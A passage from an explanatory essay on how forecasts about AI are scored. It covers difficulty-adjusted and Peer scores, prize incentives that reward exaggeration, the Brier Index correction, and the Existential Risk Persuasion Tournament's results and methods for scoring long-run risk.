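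The same paper shows how much a score depends on which questions are included. On the paper's "clean" subset of 414 questions, the community's score worsened to 0.100 and a Claude model's from 0.161 to 0.212. These averages imply that Claude scored about 0.02 and the community about 0.04 on the other 154 questions. A likely reason for Claude's lead there is that its training data included some of the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes such leaks as a common problem when researchers test AI models on past events.

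### Comparing people who answered different questions

On a platform where people choose their own questions, they can improve their average Brier score by choosing easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) adjusts for this by subtracting the question's average score from each score and dividing by the spread of scores on that question.

The Forecasting Research Institute faces a similar problem on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing AI systems with people, because the contestants have not all answered the same questions. It uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, described in its *How well can large language models predict the future?* According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score and adds back the average difficulty of all questions. This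 reduces the advantage the journalist would get from answering easy questions while the engineer answers hard ones.

| | Journalist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difficulty of the questions answered | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Average difficulty of all questions | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Adjusted score | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The journalist has the better raw score, but he did slightly worse than expected on his questions and the engineer did better than expected on hers.

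The adjusted score is only as accurate as the estimate of difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench uses the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, according to *The copier line*. Someone who copies that price therefore gets an adjusted score equal to the average difficulty. Superforecasters beat the market price by about 0.017, but on only 57 resolved questions, and those 57 count for as much in their overall score as 521 questions based on datasets. For the dataset questions, a statistical model uses all the scores to estimate every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together.

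Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the objection is sound. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by 0.017 takes more skill now than it did then, and the adjustment would not account for that.

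Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else who answered the same question, using natural logarithms and multiplying by 100. Suppose the engineer gives the dishwasher robot a 70% chance and two other people say 50% and 40%. She gets +45 if the robot arrives in time and −60 if it doesn't, so if her credence is 70%, she expects about +13. The others' answers change her score, but she can't influence them, so 70% is still her best answer.

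Everyone's Peer scores on a question add up to zero, which removes the reward for picking questions with obvious answers. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, a post on the Metaculus site, gives the example of a forecaster who has 600 Peer points and 1,200 points on a scale that compares her with a constant forecast of 50%. Answering five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" would raise her total on that scale to 1,700 and leave her Peer total at 600.

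A Peer score depends on the strength of the competition, so a forecaster can gain by choosing questions that attract weak opponents. A tournament total also depends on how many questions she answers, because an unanswered question counts as zero. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an AI system finished 33rd against 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, placing it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered the most questions, in the bottom half of that group.

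### When only first place pays

Peer scores and difficulty adjustments leave a proper scoring rule proper, because they subtract something the forecaster can't control. Prizes can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two contestants and one question, where the contestant with the better score wins the whole prize. One contestant believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival states 90%.

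| Her forecast | She wins if | Her chance of winning | Her expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | the event does not happen | 20% | 0.160 |
| 91% | the event happens | 80% | 0.172 |

Exaggerating makes her expected score only slightly worse but quadruples her chance of winning. Her rival can reason the same way and say 95%, which gives her a reason to go even higher.

Contestants do behave like this. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 edition of an annual competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. He said he had modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

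Exaggerating is more effective when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, who picks a winner of the presidential election and bases every other answer on that guess. Questions about AI can be linked just as closely. Suppose twenty of them depend on one technical advance, which has an even chance of arriving. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 95% each time scores 0.0025 if the advance arrives and 0.9025 if it doesn't. The gambler's expected score is 0.45, far worse than the honest forecaster's, but he has an even chance of finishing well ahead of her.

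### Why the best forecaster may not win

A first-place prize can go to someone other than the most accurate forecaster even when all contestants are honest. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

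Aldous's simplest illustration uses 100 questions that all have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets exactly 25 penalty points. Another contestant says 40% or 60% at random. His expected total is 26, but he beats the perfect forecaster if at least 56 of his guesses are on the correct side of 50%, which has about a one in seven chance. With ten such contestants, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is better than three in four. With hundreds of contestants whose errors vary in size, Aldous expects a winning total of around 23.

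The perfect forecaster and people who are nearly as accurate can't get lucky in this way, because they all give almost the same answers and get almost the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and there are many of them. Still, in a direct comparison, a contestant whose typical error is 10 points smaller than another's has about a 90% chance of finishing ahead.

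The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's errors by 15 points, more accurate contestants became more likely to win, though less so than one might expect. He also assumed independent errors, which he considers unrealistic because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of further questions, which is some evidence that top scores in real tournaments are not just luck. Because so many of the available AI forecasts have erred together, the simulation is probably more useful for AI as a warning against reading too much into first place than as an estimate of how often a less accurate forecaster wins.

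### Lotteries and squared scores

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that chooses its winner by a fixed rule can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must sometimes do as well as the honest one.

The proposed remedy is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning the prize. With two contestants, each one's chance is 50% plus half the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's. In the example above, the woman who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.9% chance if she reports 91%. Reporting her true belief is now her best strategy, but it improves her chance very little, and the less accurate person wins almost half the time.

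A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It almost always picks the best forecaster if there are enough questions, but it can need a very large number. In the earlier comparison of a calibrated 50% forecaster with one who always says 60%, the expected gap in their scores took 400 questions to reach two standard errors. The better forecaster wins each lottery only 50.5% of the time, so reaching the same margin in lotteries won takes 40,000 questions. This version also guarantees honesty only when forecasters believe the questions' outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of questions about AI.

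By Sylvain's calculation, Metaculus' earlier formula for dividing tournament prizes gave the best forecaster 41% of the money on average. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler, fairer tournament scores* reports that this share was sometimes more than 90%. Since March 2024, prizes have been proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. In past tournaments, this rule would have given the best forecaster 21% on average.

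Squaring favors risk mainly for forecasters with totals near zero. Suppose exaggerating lowers a forecaster's total by 20 points on average, and moves it up or down by a further 100 with equal probability. If she would otherwise finish with 600 points, exaggerating reduces her expected squared total from 360,000 to 346,400, so she should be honest. If she would otherwise finish with zero, exaggerating leaves her with either 80 or −120 points. Her expected squared total rises from zero to 3,200, because a negative total is counted as zero.

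An earlier version of the *Scores FAQ* said that forecasters with scores near zero "might win a tiny bit of money by extremizing their forecasts" and advised them to ignore this opportunity. The current version calls the system "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. A tournament about AI could have plenty of questions that are not independent of each other.

The way a platform averages scores over time can also reward dishonest forecasts. A question such as "Will an AI do this by 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. The *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a worker named Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Alex's honest forecast of being fired this year is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the platform averaged only over the time before the question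 resolved, Alex could expect 36 points for the honest forecast and 68 for forecasting 99% this week and the same 5% afterwards. The 99% forecast would determine the whole score if Alex were fired this week, but would count for only one week out of 52 otherwise.

Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. An honest forecaster then earns 56 points, compared with 48 for one who uses the trick. As a side effect, someone who correctly predicts an AI milestone that is reached years before the deadline may get a very small score.

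### The Brier Index correction

In early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it displays scores on ForecastBench. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that few people can tell what a Brier score of 0.086 means. They proposed the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' score at the time, 0.103, became 67.9%.

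The original post said that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, which is strictly proper. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this was wrong. On 5 March the institute withdrew the claim and published a correction.

On a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the index becomes one minus the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. This is the linear score, which rewards a forecaster for going to 0% or 100%. The square root keeps scores in the same order, but that is not enough to keep the rule proper, because a forecaster chooses her answer before she knows the outcome, and the square root changes how much a bad result counts against a good one.

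The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score becomes more predictable and the square root has little effect on the engineer's choice. If she has two independent questions and a credence of 70% in each, she still does best to claim certainty on both. With ten such questions, her best answer to each is about 72%. ForecastBench tests each AI system on hundreds of questions and takes the square root only after averaging, so the correction did not change any rankings. If the institute had converted each answer's score before averaging, claiming certainty would have remained the best policy for any number of questions.

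The new scale changed one headline figure, the institute's estimate of when AI systems would match superforecasters. The institute had made this estimate by drawing a straight line through past results. For the same forecasts, the line gave March 2027 with Brier scores and May 2027 with the index. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress is closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other.

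Their reassurance about large numbers of questions also depends on the questions being independent, and they note that ForecastBench covers many subjects partly for this reason. If hundreds of questions all depended on the same event, they would behave like a single question, and the index would again reward claims of certainty. A leaderboard with only questions about AI progress would be less protected against this than ForecastBench is.

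## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject specialists forecast the same dangers and argued with each other about them. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The tournament covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with questions extending to the year 2100.

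Ordinary forecasting tournaments don't suit existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* a few months before this tournament. The organizers therefore mixed distant questions with ones that would resolve within two or three years. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions held different views on the long-term ones.

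### Four stages and two kinds of reward

The tournament had 169 participants. The full 2023 report counts 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The other 89 were superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) instead gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but the full report's counts by specialty add up to 80 experts.

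The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out during the tournament.

Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate. Participants then submitted their individual forecasts again. That paper reports 59 questions and the institute reports 172. The counts probably differ because many questions covered several dates.

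The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments. Hadshar adds that the design rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had no reason to persuade teammates of forecasts they themselves thought were wrong. For questions that would take too long to resolve, the organizers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

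Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* summarizes the hope that this design would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce agreed estimates. The two groups did not reach agreement, and according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither materially changed the other's estimates in four months. Superforecasters did move closer to one another. On the date of "advanced AI", the spread of their estimates fell by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

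Several participants later partly blamed fatigue. By the time the two groups met, they had been working for months, and nothing required them to keep posting on the forum.

### Putting 38 questions on one scale

In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Their answers came in different units, such as dollars per kilogram of hydrogen and percentage points on an AI benchmark, so a grader could not simply add up the errors.

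The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports accuracy in standard deviations, which compare a score with the spread of scores among participants. For example, if the typical penalty is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, a penalty of 15 is one standard deviation better than typical. The table converts the main results into ranks, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

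| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | What it means for a participant in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | A move from the 50th percentile to the 57th |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | 1.82 | A fall from the 50th percentile to the 3rd |
| Median of all forecasts against individual forecasts | About 1 | A rise from the 50th percentile to the 84th |

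The 0.18 gap was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, a randomly chosen member of the best group would beat a randomly chosen member of the worst group only about 55% of the time. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly the same scores.

### Four surprises about AI

AI did much better than either group expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long passages). It also won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute reports the probability each group had assigned to these outcomes.

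| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to Christiano's 8% and about half of Yudkowsky's 16%. If we treat the forecast as a yes-or-no question with a deadline of July 2025, the experts score −3.54 bits and the superforecasters −5.44, a gap of 1.9 bits. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then give the experts 79% of the weight. Without a gold medal by the deadline, the superforecasters would have led by only 0.1 bits.

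The same arithmetic for the three benchmarks would give the experts another 4.1 bits, but that figure would be misleading. Forecasters predicted a score on each benchmark, so the probability of "what happened" presumably means the chance of a score at least that high. The grader sets that threshold after seeing the result, and the group that expected more progress will have given a higher probability to reaching it, whatever the result is. If AI had hardly improved, the experts would still have scored better by this measure, although their forecasts would have been further off. A fair comparison needs a threshold fixed in advance or a scoring rule for whole distributions, such as the continuous ranked probability score.

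These probabilities are more useful for checking each group against its own forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, the probability she gave to "at least this much progress" is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, so it should average 50% over many questions. The superforecasters' four figures were all 20.1% or lower, and the experts' were all 43.5% or lower. The table shows how often a calibrated forecaster would have four figures this low, depending on how closely the four outcomes are related.

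| Relationship between the four outcomes | All four at or below 20.1% | All four at or below 43.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2% | 4% |
| Half of each surprise comes from a shared cause | 3% | 15% |
| One cause decides all four | 20% | 44% |

The superforecasters look badly calibrated about AI on the first row, but on the last row they had one piece of moderately bad luck. The truth is probably in between, because better language models raise scores on all of these tests. The institute also had a reason to highlight these four results, which were among the most surprising of the 38. Like Garfinkel's list of failures, they are not a random sample.

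Low forecasts of spending on AI training are one likely shared cause of the errors on AI benchmarks. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for this spending in 2024 was $35 million, when Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Anyone who expected developers to spend so little would also expect low scores on every benchmark. The benchmark errors would then follow from a single mistake about AI, which would be little evidence about the same person's forecasts of nuclear weapons or hydrogen.

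The mistake was still serious for anyone who relied on the forecasts. If a government had asked the superforecasters in 2022 which AI abilities to prepare for, they would have said that all four outcomes were unlikely, but all four happened. Good calibration across all subjects would not have helped a government that relied on these four forecasts.

### The climate questions

Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The table compares their median forecasts for 2024 with what happened.

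| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts were further off on both questions. In these examples, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This is probably part of why the two groups had similar accuracy overall. It also weakens the idea that the AI experts did better because they understood the details of their field. That explanation may be right, but a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field would have produced the same four results.

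### Losing to "no change"

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly.

On a small set of unlikely events, an algorithm that always predicts "no change" can beat even a perfect forecaster. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. A calibrated forecaster assigns 3% to each, and the algorithm assigns 0%. There is a 54% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the algorithm gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009 on each question. If even one event happens, the forecaster finishes ahead. Her expected score is better than the algorithm's (0.0291 against 0.03, where lower is better), but a single set of 20 questions will rank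 them the wrong way more often than not. Under the log score, the algorithm would receive an infinite penalty the first time an event happened.

So losing to "no change" is only weak evidence that the participants lacked skill. It also doesn't mean that "no change" is a good way to forecast AI, since it would have done very badly on the benchmarks, where scores rose a lot.

Losing to the trend is more troubling, because any participant could have extrapolated it. Barnett made the same mistake in his bet on AI milestones. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation for the low forecasts on the Cybench hacking test in 2025, saying that respondents focused on the benchmark's difficulty and did not extend the existing trend. Tournament participants also had recent evidence, since Minerva's leap on MATH came in the first month. Yet in their final forecasts, the superforecasters still assigned a probability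 of only 9.3% to the eventual result.

A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose which years to include and whether to draw the line on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. If she starts from that line, she will still need judgment, but she will have to give a reason for each departure from it.

### What the median added

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups would have. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and this improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it was not more accurate than a forecast that extended the existing trend.

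Under squared-error scoring, the gain from averaging two forecasts can be calculated exactly. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, so their average is 30%.

| | 10% | 50% | Mean of the two scores | Score of the 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| It does not happen | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The average forecast does better by 0.04 whatever the outcome, which is the square of 20 points (0.2), the distance from each person's forecast to the average. The more people disagree, the more averaging their forecasts improves on picking one at random. A median doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it also benefits because errors in opposite directions cancel.

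Averaging forecasts does not cancel errors that everyone shares. If a typical forecaster misses by 10 points and half the variance of that error is shared, averaging 40 people's forecasts reduces the typical miss to about 7.2 points. Adding thousands more people would only reduce it to about 7.1. This is why taking the median can improve accuracy a great deal across 38 varied questions but do little for the AI benchmarks, where most people's forecasts were too low.

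### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Experts estimated higher long-run risks than superforecasters did, particularly for AI. If people with one of these views had also been more accurate on the short-run questions, outsiders would have had some reason to trust them more. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100, but found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

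A correlation near zero could mean that skill at short-run forecasting is unrelated to views on long-run risk, or that 38 questions are too few to measure skill. With 169 people, a correlation must be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck in the scores pulls the observed correlation toward zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that reflects skill. If that share is one fifth, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.13 and would probably not be statistically significant.

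That share may well be low. Distinguishing the forecasters who said 50% and 60% in the earlier comparison took 400 independent questions, while here there were only 38, many of them related. The tournament also selected participants for skill or knowledge, so their accuracy varied less than it does among people in general. Including the public would have increased the variation, but the public differs from experts in so many other ways that a correlation would be hard to interpret.

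Superforecasters were not measurably more accurate than the experts on these 38 questions, which weakens the case for dismissing the experts' higher estimates because superforecasters are more accurate. Superforecasters still have their earlier record on geopolitical questions. The results on the AI questions also do little to support the experts' higher estimates, because someone can correctly expect AI to master mathematics quickly and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

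A more basic difficulty is that the two sides may not have disagreed enough about the near future. Karger and colleagues report that people strongly convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also found much more agreement about nearer AI outcomes than about AI risk. If two people both give a benchmark result a 40% chance, its outcome provides no evidence for either one's view over the other's, even if one thinks catastrophe by 2100 is a hundred times as likely as the other does. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem when they looked for something to bet on.

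Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation. People who know their forecasts will soon be checked keep them moderate, while people forecasting a distant year can look for evidence that confirms what they already think, with little risk of embarrassment. This fits the data, but so does an explanation that doesn't involve bias. Someone may expect ordinary progress for several years and then a dangerous change once AI passes some threshold. Her short-run forecasts would be moderate and her long-run forecasts extreme even if she were honest and careful.

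### What 2030 could settle

The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. If they double the number of comparable, independent results, the share of the variation in the example above that reflects skill should rise from one fifth to one third. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.17, which is just large enough to detect. The institute will also be able to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight.

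One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster said 1% and the median AI expert 9%. If he does, the AI experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters; if he doesn't, they will lose 0.12. But the 9% comes from only five people. The median among all the experts who answered was 3%, which would reduce the gain to 1.6 bits. The outcome also depends on how Bostrom uses the term "AGI".

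Another question was when a single AI system would meet four criteria: passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answering questions well across many fields, solving interview-level programming problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. AI experts gave 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100. If a system meets the criteria in 2030, the interval score for a 90% range would penalize the experts 71 points, the width of their range, and the superforecasters 185 points, 85 for width and 100 for missing by five years. If no system has met the criteria by the end of 2030, either range could still contain the eventual date.

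The 2030 results will also cover subjects other than AI, including global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, spending on computer research in the United States, and the size of the labor force in rich countries. These should help distinguish forecasting skill from a lucky view of AI. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so that question will do little to show which group is more accurate.

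Participants made all of these forecasts by October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their scores will be based on those forecasts, and may be a poor guide to the current views of participants who have since changed their minds.

Eight years is also short compared with the 78 between the tournament and 2100. *Long range subjective probability*, co-written by Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organizers, scores a rare set of much older forecasts, which specialists made in 1988 and 1997 on questions that did not fully resolve until 2022. The questions covered only national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Tetlock and his co-authors chose these topics to give the forecasters a "sporting chance", because both rarely change and the causes of change are fairly well known. AI changes often, and the causes are less well known.

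## Probabilities of AI catastrophe that cannot yet be scored

If AI causes human extinction before 2100, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, forecasters must wait until 2100 for their results. The first problem is more serious because it means forecasts can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and another gives it zero. If people survive to score them, the first gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the second gets 0, where lower is better. Brier scoring normally rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe, but here it rewards them for saying zero whatever they believe.

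A permanent collapse short of extinction could take even longer to confirm. One definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute requires the human population to stay below one million for at least a million years.

In a prepaid bet, the pessimist receives money now and repays it with interest if the catastrophe doesn't happen, but such bets reveal little about the beliefs of someone who could have borrowed the money at a lower interest rate. Forecasters' short-run accuracy is easy to score, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament it did not correlate with their estimates of long-run risk. Researchers have also tried grading forecasters against each other and looking for events before 2030 that should change people's estimates of the risk by 2100.

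### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for scoring forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve. Organizers divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster says 20% and the other team's median is 5%, the penalty is (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, which the organizers can calculate on the day forecasting closes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar reward for its long-run questions.

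The method encourages honesty if the engineer respects the other team and thinks its members have seen the same evidence. Her best guess at their answer is then the same as her best guess at the truth. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and her best answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. If she believes 20%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%.

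Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. A lazy guess gives zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modeling gives 500 million. If the three win a prize only when their answers match, then once they share an answer, even zero, nobody gains by being the only one to change it. One remedy is to include someone the others know to be diligent. This works only if everyone expects diligent people to reach the same answer, which is a poor assumption about AI risk.

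A forecaster might also leave out evidence that she thinks the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But one person's discovery won't move the team's median unless she persuades many of the others, which may be harder with a theoretical argument about AI than with a published statistic.

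### The experimental evidence

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within four weeks, about subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win them by lottery. The figures below are median errors on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

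| Group | Error of the median forecasts | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, predicting superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as predicting the outcomes. On the second measure it did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

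The second result is hard to interpret because the measure isn't proper. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of a forecaster's five percentiles. If the outcome is a temperature of 75 degrees, a forecaster whose percentiles are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a penalty of 1,125, while one who writes 80 five times, in effect claiming certainty, gets only 125. The people scored against superforecasters may therefore have had worse distributions, or just wider ones.

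A larger limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy prizes. The second group was predicting the forecasts of people who expected to be checked against actual outcomes within a month. Members of a panel on extinction in 2100 would not have that incentive to be accurate.

The second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies, assuming the government introduced it immediately. Nobody could observe most of these outcomes. The two teams ranked the policies for 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, and some later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true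 beliefs. The other seven put the average difference between their reported and true beliefs at about 15%.

The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and other people could check those predictions. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Rewards for agreement gave neither team a reason to correct an error they shared.

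Forecasts of AI progress have had this kind of shared error. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. A forecaster who privately believed 30%, and correctly guessed that the others would say 5%, would have faced these penalties:

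| Her answer | Squared distance from the others' 5% | Brier score after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.0625 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.90 |

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching other forecasters' predictions, so it can reward a forecaster for hiding a better forecast that the others don't share. The outcome soon exposes this problem when the question is about this year, but forecasts about 2100 could be scored on agreement instead of accuracy for the rest of the century.

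### Scoring against a combined forecast

A proxy score replaces the outcome with an estimate of its probability, usually one that combines many people's forecasts. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues worked out the theory and tested a proxy version of the Brier score on data from a geopolitical tournament. The proxy version was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions.

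The advantage comes from removing the luck in each outcome. In an earlier example, it took 400 questions to tell a calibrated forecaster who says 50% from one who says 60%. Suppose a grader instead scores them against a proxy that averages 50% and typically varies by 5 points from one question to the next. The calibrated forecaster's expected lead is still 0.01 per question, but its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so four questions are enough. If the proxy averages 60% instead, the grader will rank the wrong forecaster first just as quickly.

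Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, applied the idea to language models by scoring each model against a combination of the other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with Brier scores on resolved questions and predicted a model's later performance almost as well as Brier scores did. They were also much less noisy over time.

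The results depended heavily on how Hege and Kutyniok combined the forecasts. Simple means and medians could perform poorly, which is a concern for reciprocal scoring because it uses a median. They had more success averaging the logarithms of the odds and then "extremizing", or moving the result away from 50%. If three models' forecasts are 10%, 20% and 30%, the mean and the median are both 20%. Averaging the log odds gives 18.6%, and multiplying that average by 1.5 gives 9.8%. The usual reason for extremizing is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays closer to 50% than someone with all of it would.

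Researchers can choose a good multiplier for ordinary questions by testing it against outcomes, but they have no such outcomes for AI catastrophe. The same multiplier of 1.5 turns a combined forecast of 2% into 0.3%, so a model's forecast of 2% would score worse than a forecast of 0.3% purely because of the grader's assumption.

### The concerned and the skeptical

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the source of their disagreement. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by others in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

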